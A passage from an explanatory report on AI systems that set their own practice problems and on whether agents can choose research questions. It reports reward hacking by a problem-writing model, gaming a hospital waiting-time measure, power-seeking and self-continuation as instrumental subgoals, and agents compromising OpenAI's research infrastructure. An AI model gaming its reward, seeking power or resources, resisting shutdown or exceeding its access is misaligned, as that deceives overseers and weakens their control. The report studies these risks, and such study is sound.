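1. It copied an existing obstacle course and changed it slightly at random, for example by widening a gap or raising a stump.
2. It kept the new course only if the current walkers found it neither too easy nor too hard.
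3. Each walker trained on its own course.
4. Every so often, POET tried the walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor did better than the resident, a copy of the visitor took over.

Some of the resulting walkers crossed courses that walkers trained only on those courses never crossed. One walker had settled into shuffling along flat ground on a bent knee. A copy of it moved to a course with stumps, where it learned to stand up, and its descendant later returned to flat ground and walked much faster. A designer trying to improve walking on flat ground would probably not have thought of adding stumps.

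PAIRED, from researchers at Berkeley and Google in 2020, trained a network to design mazes. If the designer earned a reward whenever the learner failed, it could simply wall off the exit. PAIRED therefore added a second learner, which sided with the designer, and used the difference between their scores:

designer's reward = ally's score − learner's score

In the five-by-five maze from the start of this report, suppose the ally gets out in eight moves and scores 3, while the learner takes twelve and scores −1. The designer earns the difference, 4. If there is no way out, both run out of time with the same score and the designer earns nothing. The designer therefore does best by building solvable mazes that the learner does not yet solve well. Learners trained this way did better on unfamiliar mazes than learners trained on mazes with randomly placed walls.

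POET and PAIRED both worked within a small range that people had set. POET could change the obstacles but not the walker's goal, and PAIRED could only rearrange a maze.

### A model that writes its own exercises

A language model can propose a much wider range of problems because it can write them in words or code. The difficulty is knowing the right answers. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, got round this by using short Python programs, since running a program gives its correct output. A single language model plays two roles, the proposer and the solver:

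1. As proposer, the model sees a few of its earlier problems and writes a different one, consisting of a program and an input.
2. Python runs the program twice. The system throws the problem away if the program crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives two different outputs. Otherwise the output becomes the correct answer.
3. As solver, the model attempts the problem several times without running the code, and Python checks each attempt.
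4. Training strengthens the behaviour that earned high rewards in each role.

Suppose the program squares a number and gives the remainder after division by 7, so the input 10 gives 2. The solver may have to predict the output from the program and the input, or it may get the program and the output 2 and have to find any input that works, such as 3. In a third kind of task, it gets some inputs and outputs with a short description, and has to write a program that also works on pairs it wasn't given. The researchers supplied one example to start the process, a program that returns its input unchanged.

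The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer earns:

0 if p = 0 or p = 1, and otherwise 1 − p

R-Zero, a similar system from the same year, rewards problems that the solver gets right half the time and subtracts a penalty for repetition.

| Share of attempts solved | Proposer's reward in Absolute Zero | Proposer's reward in R-Zero, before the penalty |
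|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues' formula gives the highest reward for problems that the solver almost always fails, although they describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. If the solver succeeds once in eight attempts, the proposer receives a reward of 0.875.

Neither formula measures whether the solver learns anything. Suppose a program scrambles a number through a thousand steps and prints a digit from 1 to 8. A solver that can only guess will be right about one time in eight, so this problem also earns the proposer a reward of about 0.875 in Absolute Zero, though practising on it is useless.

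Absolute Zero still improved every model the researchers tried. Each score in the table below is an average of results on coding and mathematics tests. The last column gives the score of the best model that started from the same point but trained on problems collected by people.

| Starting model | Before | After Absolute Zero | After human-made problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 48.6 |
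| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 20.5 |

Zhao and colleagues report that their model beat the previous best by 1.8 points, but the two models, which scored 50.4 and 48.6, were trained from different starting models. When the starting model was the same, training on self-made problems gave better results in one comparison and worse results in two. On the mathematics tests alone, Absolute Zero averaged 39.1, while a version of the Coder model trained on 484,000 human-made problems averaged 45.8.

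The Coder model's mathematics average nevertheless rose by 15.2 points, a striking gain for a model that had practised only on programs. Part of this gain may reflect abilities that Qwen models already had, as in the random-reward experiments described earlier. Llama's mathematics average, by comparison, rose by only 3.4 points.

The proposer's reward accounted for only a small part of the improvement. When the researchers trained only the solver, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 45.4, a gain of 5.6 points compared with 7 in the full system. Hiding the earlier problems from the proposer lowered the score more, to 43.8, perhaps because the new problems were less varied. Most of the benefit therefore came from practising on varied problems with reliable answers.

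Researchers have since adapted the method to other subjects. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) uses it for optimisation problems. The proposer writes a mathematical formulation, code that solves it and a story that describes it in words. The solver is given only the story and has to reconstruct the formulation and the code. The system drops any problem that the solver gets right in none or all of eight attempts. Half of the remaining training sample consists of problems solved only once or twice.

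### Why does the improvement stop?

The gains from self-made problems tend to come early. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang et al., 2025) reports that R-Zero soon stopped improving. R-Zero has no outside check on its answers and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. If the solver usually makes the same mistake, training reinforces it, and the next round of problems builds on it. Yu and colleagues call this concept drift. They also describe a loss of variety, in which the proposer returns to familiar kinds of problem.

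R-Few gives the proposer up to five human-written examples at a time and mixes some human-written problems into the solver's training. The R-Few paper compares systems by their average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning, taking the Absolute Zero and SPICE results from an earlier paper.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.9 | 52.8 |
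| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| SPICE, which takes questions and answers from documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few with about 2,300 human problems | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with about 11,600 human problems | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, with 232,000 human problems | 54.3 | 56.0 |

Adding a modest amount of human material made practice on self-generated problems more effective for both the larger and smaller models. For the larger model, this method, R-Few, did slightly better than training on about 20 times as many human problems, but the smaller model still did best with the full human set.

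*Dr. Zero* (2026) reports the same pattern for agents that search for information, with substantial early gains and little or no improvement in later rounds. Not every system has stalled so soon. *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models on questions about images, reports that an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 50.7 to 54.1 per cent on visual mathematics in three rounds, and that average accuracy reached 56.6 per cent after five. Five rounds are too few to rule out a later plateau.

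One explanation is that language lacks the rules that prevent this kind of decline in games. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) points out that nothing outside the two models certifies that a question is hard. In chess, a stronger opponent automatically creates a harder problem, and the rules exclude illegal moves. In language, a proposer can write a question that is long, obscure or ambiguous, and the solver's low success rate makes it look good.

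Performance can also collapse. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and predict their output. They varied the rewards and, separately, whether a filter removed programs that crashed or gave different outputs on two runs. Before training, the model predicted 14 per cent of the test outputs correctly. Accuracy rose to between 67 and 71 per cent in the three runs with the filter and fell below 1 per cent in all four runs without it.

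In some of these runs, the solver answered each problem 16 times, and the reward for each answer was the share of the 16 that matched it. If 12 answers matched, each of those 12 earned 0.75. Without the filter, the model learned to give the same wrong answer every time, which earned the maximum reward of 1. With the filter, the same reward worked well. Checking the solver's answers against Python did not prevent failure when the filter was off, because the training set filled up with programs whose output could change each time they ran, leaving no stable answer to learn.

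To test whether this depended on Python, Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny language whose programs always output a single whole number. Solvers rewarded for agreement still got worse, but those checked against the true output stayed near their starting level without a filter, because the language itself excluded ambiguous problems. An environment with exact rules therefore excludes some of the problems a filter would otherwise have to remove, which is one reason self-made practice is easier in toy environments.

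The filter also had to be fairly strict. Accuracy was still 65 per cent when the filter let through 20 per cent of the faulty programs, but fell below 1 per cent when it let through 40 per cent. A broader average over several tests was still slightly above its starting level at the 40 per cent setting, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the failure.

The model eventually stopped improving even with the strict filter. Late in training, fewer than 1 per cent of the proposer's problems entered the training set, mostly because the others were no longer the right difficulty for the solver. In one run, progress was fast for 160 steps, slowed as the model revisited old problems, and stopped after about 440. Pu and colleagues suggest adding problems from outside from time to time.

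### Practising for one theorem

A proposer with no target has no reason to prefer useful problems to merely difficult ones. DeepMind's AlphaProof had a target. The previous section described its general training on formal proofs, but for the hardest problems it also trained on many altered versions of the theorem it was trying to prove, a method called test-time reinforcement learning. It works roughly like this:

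1. People or a program translate the theorem into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.
2. A language model writes a large number of variants, including special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps.
3. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove the variants as well as the original, and Lean checks its attempts.
4. Training on the successful proofs improves the network, which then attempts the remaining variants and the original again.

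For example, suppose the target is to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. Two variants might be to prove that it is divisible by 2 and that it is divisible by 3, which together prove the target. Another might be to prove that n⁵ − n is divisible by 30, which uses similar reasoning. A variant might also be false, such as the statement that n³ − n is always divisible by 12, which fails for n = 2. Lean would never accept a proof of that statement, but disproving it could still be useful practice.

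AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad, including one that only five human contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and together the two reached the silver-medal standard (Google DeepMind, 2024). People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. According to a press summary from Nature Asia, AlphaProof's developers acknowledge that it has limitations on other kinds of difficult problem.

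The Olympiad result does not show how much the variants contributed, but a later experiment tested a similar method piece by piece. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, took 3,323 theorems in Lean and a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to write proofs. For each unsolved theorem, a copy of the model wrote a simpler related problem. Another copy, the guide, scored how relevant and clearly stated this problem was. The problem-writer's reward was a product:

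reward = (1 − p) × guide's score

As in Absolute Zero, p is the share of attempts that succeed. The first factor was zero if the solver never succeeded or if the problem was among the easiest 30 per cent in its batch. A problem that was solved in two of eight attempts and that the guide scored 0.4 out of 1 would earn 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3. An equally difficult problem unrelated to the theorem would earn almost nothing.

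Bailey and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed, and compared each version with ordinary reinforcement learning on the theorems alone.

| How the practice problems were made | Result |
|---|---|
| The writer never saw the unsolved theorems, and there was no guide | No better than ordinary training |
| A fixed writer saw the theorems, as in AlphaProof | Better, but the solver soon mastered what it wrote |
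| The writer saw the theorems and learned, without a guide | Better again, with a projected limit of 65.5% of theorems solved |
| The full system, with the guide | Best, with a projected limit of 67.1% |

The top row is the clearest evidence that a problem can be difficult without being relevant. The writer in that row produced many problems that were hard but solvable for the solver, and practising on them did not help the solver prove more of the target theorems.

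Without the guide, the problem-writer learned to make problems hard without making them useful, which is reward hacking. More than 80 per cent of its problems ended up with conclusions that joined several statements with "or", compared with under 10 per cent of the original theorems, and conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The guide prevented this, though its effect on the final result was small. The projected limits differ by 1.6 points, and the researchers advise caution about differences below 1.1.

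The full system eventually solved more of the theorems than a related model with 671 billion parameters did in four attempts at each. By then, the small model had made about 1,900 attempts per theorem, including attempts at its own practice problems. It had also trained on these same theorems, so the comparison doesn't show that it was better at proving theorems in general. A more telling result is that the full system solved almost 10 per cent of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary training never solved.

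*Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) applies the idea to difficult coding problems without relying on a verifier. It warns that the proposer may write invalid or uninformative problems and that the solver may become too specialised in whatever the proposer writes.

### Who decides what is relevant?

In these language-model systems, people chose the field. They also supplied a way to check the answers, except in systems like R-Zero, which are prone to drift. Within those limits, the proposer in Absolute Zero chose the difficulty and form of its problems, but its reward did not depend on whether anybody needed the skills they taught. AlphaProof's variants were relevant because they resembled a theorem people had picked.

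Even the guide in Bailey and colleagues' system depended on human judgement. The researchers identified flaws in the problems from a long trial run, then rewrote the guide's instructions until it gave low scores to problems with those flaws. They expect harder theorems to require a guide that learns for itself which intermediate problems help.

*CompassPlay* (2026) measures relevance more directly. It compares how training on a new problem would change the solver's weights with how training on a set of reference problems would change them, and gives the proposer a higher reward if the two changes are in a similar direction. Unlike a success rate, this measures what the solver would learn. But for coding, the reference set is a fixed external collection with correct solutions, so people still define the direction in which the solver should improve.

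The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that self-play of this kind works very well where a program can check the answers. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) notes that without a measure of success, a proposer can't tell which tasks are just beyond the solver's ability, so its tasks may swing between trivial and far too hard. Suppose a model sets itself the task of calming an angry client. It can write both sides of the conversation, but if it also decides whether the client was satisfied, it may practise replies that wouldn't satisfy a real client.

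### Subproblems within a single life

Richard Sutton's design for an agent, OaK (short for Options and Knowledge), ties practice to a purpose in another way. The agent already has a main reward to pursue, and it sets itself subproblems to help it get more of that reward. This fits Sutton's view, described in the previous section, that the world is too big for designers to prepare an agent for everything. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), an abstract of one of his talks, gives five steps, which the agent would repeat throughout its life:

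1. It builds a feature, a number that describes some aspect of its situation.
2. It sets itself the subtask of reaching situations where the feature is high.
3. It learns a skill that achieves this. Sutton calls it an option, meaning a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop.
4. It learns a model of the skill, which predicts where it will end up and how much reward it will collect on the way.
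5. It plans with these models, considering whole skills as well as single moves.

The plan depends on choosing good subtasks. A natural one is to reach a doorway by the shortest path, since an agent has to pass through doorways to get anywhere. But the shortest path may cross something the agent should avoid. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that a subtask should keep the main reward and add a bonus for stopping where the feature is high. The agent looks for the behaviour and stopping point that maximise the expected value of:

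R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᴷ⁻¹R_K + γᴷ⁻¹z(S_K)

Here R₁ to R_K are the ordinary rewards up to step K, when the skill stops, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The last term depends on the state S_K where the agent stops:

z(s) = v(s) + (w̄ − w) x(s)

The value v(s) is the agent's current estimate of the main reward still to come from state s, and x(s) is the level of the feature in that state. The weight w is how much the feature currently contributes to that estimate, and w̄ is one of the highest values w has had.

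Suppose a delivery robot has a feature that equals 1 at a charging point and 0 elsewhere. With a full battery, w is 0, but it has been as high as 5 when the battery was low. If v at the charging point is 20, then z is 20 + (5 − 0) × 1 = 25, so the robot can learn how to reach the charging point before it needs to recharge. If a short route incurs 8 points in penalties and a longer one incurs 2, the totals are 17 and 23 when γ is close to 1. The robot therefore learns the longer route, whereas it would learn the short one if the subtask counted only steps.

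Sutton and colleagues tested this in a grid with two rooms joined by a hallway. The agent started in one room, earned 1 point for reaching a goal in the other, and lost 1 point for each step in a region between the start and the hallway. One version learned a reward-respecting skill that reached the hallway by going around this region, while another learned to take the shortest path through it. The researchers then gave a planner accurate models of the four basic moves and one of the skills, and counted how many times the planner had to look ahead before it found the value of the best route.

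Planning was much faster with the reward-respecting skill than with the basic moves alone. The shortest-path skill made it slower than having no skill, perhaps because in every square the planner had to consider an extra choice that was rarely worth taking. All versions eventually found the best route, so a good subtask only saved computation.

A second test used four rooms and four hallways, and each move went in the intended direction two thirds of the time. Planning was fastest with reward-respecting skills, followed by shortest-path skills and then two established methods for discovering skills. One of those methods, option-critic, also learned from the main reward, but its skills were poor in much of the grid. Planning with basic moves alone started slowly but finished with a slightly higher estimated value than the rest, though the researchers think this difference may not be meaningful.

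The size of the bonus matters too. In the two-room grid, a maximum weight w̄ of 1 or 10 worked well. With 100, the bonus outweighed the penalties, and the agent went straight through the penalized region as if following the shortest path.

These experiments tested only part of OaK, in toy environments. The researchers supplied the features, one for each square of the grid, and chose hallways as the subtasks. The agent learned its skills, then models of those skills, and then planned, whereas OaK is supposed to do all three at once. Sutton and colleagues left several parts for later work, including how an agent would use the results of planning to decide which features are worth building. In 2025 Sutton was still presenting the architecture in outline and referring to separate work on its parts.

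The most important untested step is getting an agent to find its own subproblems. A grid with 72 squares has 72 obvious features, but a robot's camera could provide millions, nearly all of them useless as goals. The agent can use the main reward to judge a feature it has tried, but trying each one takes experience and computing power. OaK also takes the main reward as given. If the delivery robot's designers forgot to penalise blocking the pavement, it would learn skills consistent with that reward and still block the pavement.

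## Would a highly capable agent still need problems chosen for it?

Suppose later researchers complete Sutton's OaK design, and an agent learns to break any large task into useful smaller ones. Whether it would still need problems chosen for it depends on which of three claims is meant. It might need simplified problems because real attempts use too many resources, even if it picks the problems itself, as an engineer does when she builds her own test rig. It might need people to pick the problems because it picks badly. Or people might have good reasons to keep picking them even if the agent picks well.

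### When is a simplified problem worth its price?

In an invented example, an agent has to learn to fold hospital gowns, and each real trial costs $50. If it practises only on real gowns, it needs 200 trials, which cost $10,000. It could instead practise first in a simulation that costs $1,000 to build and $1,000 to run. If the simulation is faithful, the agent then needs only 40 real trials, for a total of $4,000. If the simulated cloth behaves too differently from real cloth, the agent still needs 180, for a total of $11,000.

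The simulation is cheaper on average than the real trials if it has a better than one in seven chance of being faithful. At exactly one in seven, its expected cost is $4,000 × 1/7 + $11,000 × 6/7 = $10,000, the same as the real trials.

If a more capable agent learns five times as much from each real trial, it needs 40 trials without a simulation, 8 after a faithful one and 36 after an unfaithful one. But it may also be a better programmer, able to build and run the simulation for a tenth of the price.

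| | Real trials only | Faithful simulation | Unfaithful simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | $10,000 | $4,000 | $11,000 |
| More capable agent, simulation at the old price | $2,000 | $2,400 | $3,800 |
| More capable agent, simulation at a tenth of the price | $2,000 | $600 | $2,000 |

In the middle row, the agent should skip the simulation, since even a faithful one takes more resources than it saves. In the bottom row, the agent should always use the simulation, because even the worst outcome takes the same resources as skipping it. A more capable agent needs fewer resources for both real and simplified practice, and either requirement could fall faster.

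The agent's skill does not change what a mistake costs. If each trial risked a $5,000 machine, the more capable agent would spend $200,000 training only on real trials. With a simulation at the old price it would spend $42,000, or $182,000 if the simulation was unfaithful, so even a poor simulation would save money. People also tend to give better workers harder jobs. An agent that masters gowns in 40 trials may be put in charge of the whole laundry, where it would again have a lot to learn.

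Scientists and engineers are highly capable, and they still use simplified problems. The Wright brothers' 1901 glider produced about a third of the lift they had expected. They built a small wind tunnel, tested well over a hundred miniature wings in a few weeks, and used the results to design their next glider. Building and flying that many full-sized gliders would have taken years and put their lives at risk.

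A miniature wing can mislead, however. At speeds well below that of sound, air flows around a model as it does around the full-sized wing only if the two have the same Reynolds number:

density × speed × length / viscosity

A one-twentieth-scale model tested in ordinary air at the same speed as the full-size aircraft has one-twentieth of the aircraft's Reynolds number. In the early 1920s, American government engineers therefore built a wind tunnel inside a steel tank and compressed the air to 20 atmospheres. This made the air 20 times as dense but hardly changed its viscosity, so the two Reynolds numbers matched. Like Minsky and Papert's engineer with her frictionless machine, they could use an inaccurate model because they knew how it differed from the real thing.

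Biologists use model organisms for similar reasons. Fruit flies produce a new generation in about ten days, and nobody could breed people for an experiment. But an animal can differ from a human patient in a way nobody has thought to check. In a London drug trial in 2006, six healthy volunteers became critically ill after a dose 500 times smaller than one monkeys had tolerated. Researchers later traced the reaction to a difference between human and monkey immune cells.

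Hassabis's goal is a simulated cell that would take over much of the work biologists do with living material. He told Manyika that it could make experiments perhaps orders of magnitude faster, with exploration done in simulation and the laboratory kept for validation. As in the gown example, many trials on a substitute would come before a few on the real thing. Greater ability has not led scientists to give up simplified problems, and there is little reason to expect that it would lead an AI agent to do so, although scientists mostly choose and build their own.

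### Choosing an experiment and choosing a question

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern makes a case for letting agents choose their own problems. He was responding to Holden Karnofsky, who suggested in 2011 and 2012 that even very advanced AI could work like Google Maps. A "tool AI" like this calculates the best options and displays them, and a person decides what to do. An "agent AI" carries out the best option itself. Gwern argues that agents will beat tools commercially because they don't have to wait for a person, and that they will be more intelligent because a system that can act can decide what to learn from.

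Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a material cracks. A tool that learns only from tests people have already done would need about 2,000 of them, at randomly chosen temperatures, to narrow the answer to a range of one degree on average. An agent can choose each test based on earlier results. It tries 500 degrees first, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and halves the range each time. After ten tests, the range is just under one degree.

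Real tests are noisier than this, and the saving is usually much smaller. But Gwern gives other reasons to expect a saving. A million random movements of a robot arm might not include a single successful grip, so a system that only studied the recordings would never learn what success looks like. An agent that tries its best guess, and then variations on it, can work its way to a successful grip. Human experts avoid the worst mistakes, so their data don't show what happens after one.

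Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can do whatever a tool can, since it can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. He says this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help and enough time for its exploration to pay off. He adds that such systems are harder to build and can need much more computing power, and that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.

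In all these examples, somebody has already chosen the problem. The agent chooses which temperature to test, but the laboratory decided that cracking was worth studying. Hassabis told Manyika that "asking the right question is the hardest part of science", that nobody fully understands how human experts do it, and that AI systems can't do it yet. He thinks solving a hard problem is useful, but coming up with a conjecture as meaningful as the Riemann hypothesis is much harder.

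One test Hassabis suggests is to train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Another is whether a system that has learned to play Go could invent a game as elegant. These tests set a very high standard. Almost no physicist alive in 1910 would have passed the first, yet many chose sensible problems. An agent could fail these tests and still choose problems as well as an ordinary research group.

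Gwern and Hassabis therefore disagree less than they seem to. An agent that chooses its next experiment very well may still be unable to judge which field is worth experimenting in. Many smaller choices fall between these two extremes, such as which method to try, which intermediate result to aim for, and when to give up. Evidence from 2026 helps show where current systems fall in this range.

### Who set the problems in AI companies' own research?

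AI companies now use their own systems to develop the next ones. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day that a person worked. All the figures are OpenAI's own, and it calls its measurements preliminary.

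OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's six phases of AI research: decide what to work on, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Every category grew between January and August. Most of the output in January was code, and by August agents were also giving much more technical help and monitoring more training runs. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the output.

That share may understate how much the agents influence decisions. "Drop the second method and test the first on a larger model" is one short sentence, but it could occupy a team for a month, and the code for the test might run to thousands of lines. The record of interventions is more informative. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed a researcher to intervene at least once, even though the problem was already set.

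OpenAI also states that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, though it might keep that arrangement even if the agents could do the job. According to Business Report's *OpenAI's AI agents are now outworking humans*, the automated researcher that OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028 would generate research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

Anthropic published a different measure the same month, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels:

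| Level | What the AI does | Anthropic's result for August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | With AL4, more than 90% of AI research and development |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26%, up from less than 1% in February |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Identifies the problem, works out what to do, then develops, tests and deploys a solution | None of the work measured |

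The word "leads" can mislead, because at AL4 a person still writes the prompt that sets the task. An AI identifies the problem itself only at AL5. These results are also self-reported, and Anthropic derived them from internal records such as Slack messages. They are good evidence that people now describe research tasks in less detail than they did in February, but not that Claude decides what the research is for.

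An earlier comparison by Anthropic comes closer to testing judgement. According to gentic.news, the company compared models' choices of the next step in a research session with the researcher's own. The best model's choice was better than the researcher's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Anthropic thought people were still better at choosing which problems matter and at seeing when an approach is a dead end. But abandoning an approach is also a next step, so people's advantage in recognising dead ends may already be shrinking.

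Outside researchers have tested agents on problems where the goal is fixed but the method is open. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, started from 1,387 papers presented at leading conferences in 2025. A language model and a set of filters cut them to 90, and people chose five. For each of the five, the researchers kept the data, the scoring program and the older methods that the paper had improved on, but removed the paper's new method. An agent then had up to 24 hours to invent its own.

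An agent based on GPT-5 beat the older methods in one of 15 attempts. In that attempt, which involved explaining predictions about data that change over time, it also beat the original researchers' method. The agent completed about a quarter of the subtasks on average, and it stopped making progress after roughly nine hours. Its typical faults included overconfidence in weak hypotheses and poor time management.

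GPT-5 dates from August 2025. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable, but much stronger models have appeared since, so the low success rate probably doesn't describe current agents. The experiment is more useful for showing which part of research was difficult. By then, according to Anthropic, AI systems had gone in 15 months from reproducing the results of published papers about 20 per cent of the time to saturating the benchmark for that task. Reproducing a paper requires no original ideas. Thinking of a good method was evidently much harder, even though people had already chosen the question, the data and the score.

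The newest outside evidence comes from METR, which studied Anthropic's research for 11 weeks and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Human researchers remained in control and used the models mainly as research assistants. METR saw "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

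Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the speed-up, 1.3 to 3 times, and two reasons for caution. The underlying index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real gain. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. According to Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, one conclusion is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full reply, in which he defends the redactions as a way to avoid showing other developers how to go faster.

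### Four thousand questions from people

Mathematics has the most impressive recent results and the clearest record of who posed the problems. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* traces them to an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. For most of these, the task was to prove an existing conjecture, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI publikuje 722 článků týkajících se nevyřešených matematických problémů*.

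People therefore selected both the problems and the results. OpenAI picked about 4,000 conjectures that mathematicians had posed, often decades earlier. Chip.pl's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026) reports that its staff then chose the results that seemed most significant to them. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9 per cent, but this isn't a success rate, because OpenAI may have left out correct results that it found dull, and some of the results it published may be wrong.

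On 7 October the company withdrew three manuscripts after someone found a sign error in a proof, and it revised 14 others. About 42 per cent of the main results have a computer-checkable version in Lean (figures from Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*). Such a check can show that a proof is valid, but not whether the theorem matters.

The model must still have chosen many problems for itself. A long proof depends on intermediate results, and whoever writes it has to guess which ones are both true and useful. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, which would mean no mathematician suggested the intermediate steps. If accurate, this is strong evidence that a capable agent can pick good subproblems once it has a goal. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician, advises treating the claim as unverified until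 others can use the model and repeat the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, which quotes both statements, adds that OpenAI did not publish the prompts.

The same pattern appears in other recent work. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to problems on which nobody had advanced the main result for at least a decade. Paul Erdős, who had unusually good taste in questions, posed hundreds of problems before his death in 1996, and they have become one of AI developers' main tests. Epoch AI has built a benchmark from them. A catalogue lists 1,217, of which 652 are unsolved.

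In September OpenAI also claimed to have settled the Navier–Stokes problem, on whether the equations for a flowing liquid can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which Hassabis had given as examples of questions AI could not have come up with. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the agents took about 88 hours and that the institute awarding the prize called the problem "apparently" solved, pending review. If the proof holds, it will show that AI systems can solve problems this hard, but it will not be evidence that they can come up with such problems themselves.

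None of this shows that agents can't choose good problems, because people set the main question in every case and the systems never had the chance to try. A fairer test would have agents and specialists propose problems in the same field, hide who proposed which, and compare how much other researchers built on the answers. That could take years, and the delay is also an obstacle to training. A proof checker can check a proof within minutes, but the importance of a question may not become clear for a generation. An agent would have to learn from expert opinion or the history of past problems, and might then learn to imitate the experts' taste.

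### Relevant to whose goal?

Even if all these obstacles disappeared and an agent could choose problems better than any committee, its choices would still have to be judged against a goal. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to reduce the waiting time in its emergency department. The agent could choose to work on predicting how many patients will arrive on Saturday night, which would help the hospital and reduce the measured wait. It could also choose to work on registering patients later, so that the clock starts after they have already queued. This would reduce the measured wait too, but it wouldn't help the patients.

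Predicting Saturday's arrivals is an instrumental subgoal, something an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. Most instrumental subgoals are harmless, like the delivery robot's trips to its charging point. Some researchers worry about subgoals that help with almost any goal. More computing power, money or access to other systems would be useful for predicting arrivals, proving theorems or selling shoes. Continuing to operate would also help, since a switched-off agent can't do any of these things.

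A small example shows why such subgoals recur. An agent stands in front of two doors. The left door leads to one outcome and the right door to three, and the agent's designers are equally likely to have given it any of the four as its goal. In three of the four cases, the agent does best by going right because its goal is behind that door, even if it places no value on having options.

This argument doesn't prove that real agents will seek power. Designers don't assign goals at random, and an agent may not plan far enough ahead to benefit from gathering general resources. A designer can also penalise or block a subgoal. But the example does suggest that knowing an agent's main goal is harmless isn't enough to predict its subproblems. Gwern repeats Nick Bostrom's point in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a system rewarded for accurate predictions could do better by making the world simpler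 and easier to predict.

In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. OpenAI says it temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments and restored it with many more restrictions. The discovery alone isn't enough to tell what the agents were trying to achieve, but it makes it harder to assume that agents will look for solutions only within the limits their designers intended.

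### What people lose when they stop setting the problem

Choosing problems is one of the main ways people control research. A government that funds work on malaria rather than baldness has made a moral choice, whether or not its scientists succeed. If an agent chooses by estimating which project will give the largest measurable gain, it has to put a value on each outcome, using values that somebody supplied, perhaps without noticing.

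People also lose the knowledge they would have gained from working out what to ask. A mathematician who spends a year looking for the right question learns which versions are trivial, which are false and what an answer would change. Someone who receives only the question and its proof has to reconstruct all this. Mediafax reports that the independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on its October release called publication "a first step" towards human understanding, not the end of it.

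The skill of choosing problems can decline. Gwern compares people who supervise good automatic systems with drivers who follow satellite navigation and no longer know the way. In Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*, one expert says universities should put more emphasis on formulating problems and checking results critically, and less on the practical side of completing proofs. This may be difficult, because students usually learn what makes a good problem by struggling with many that other people have set.

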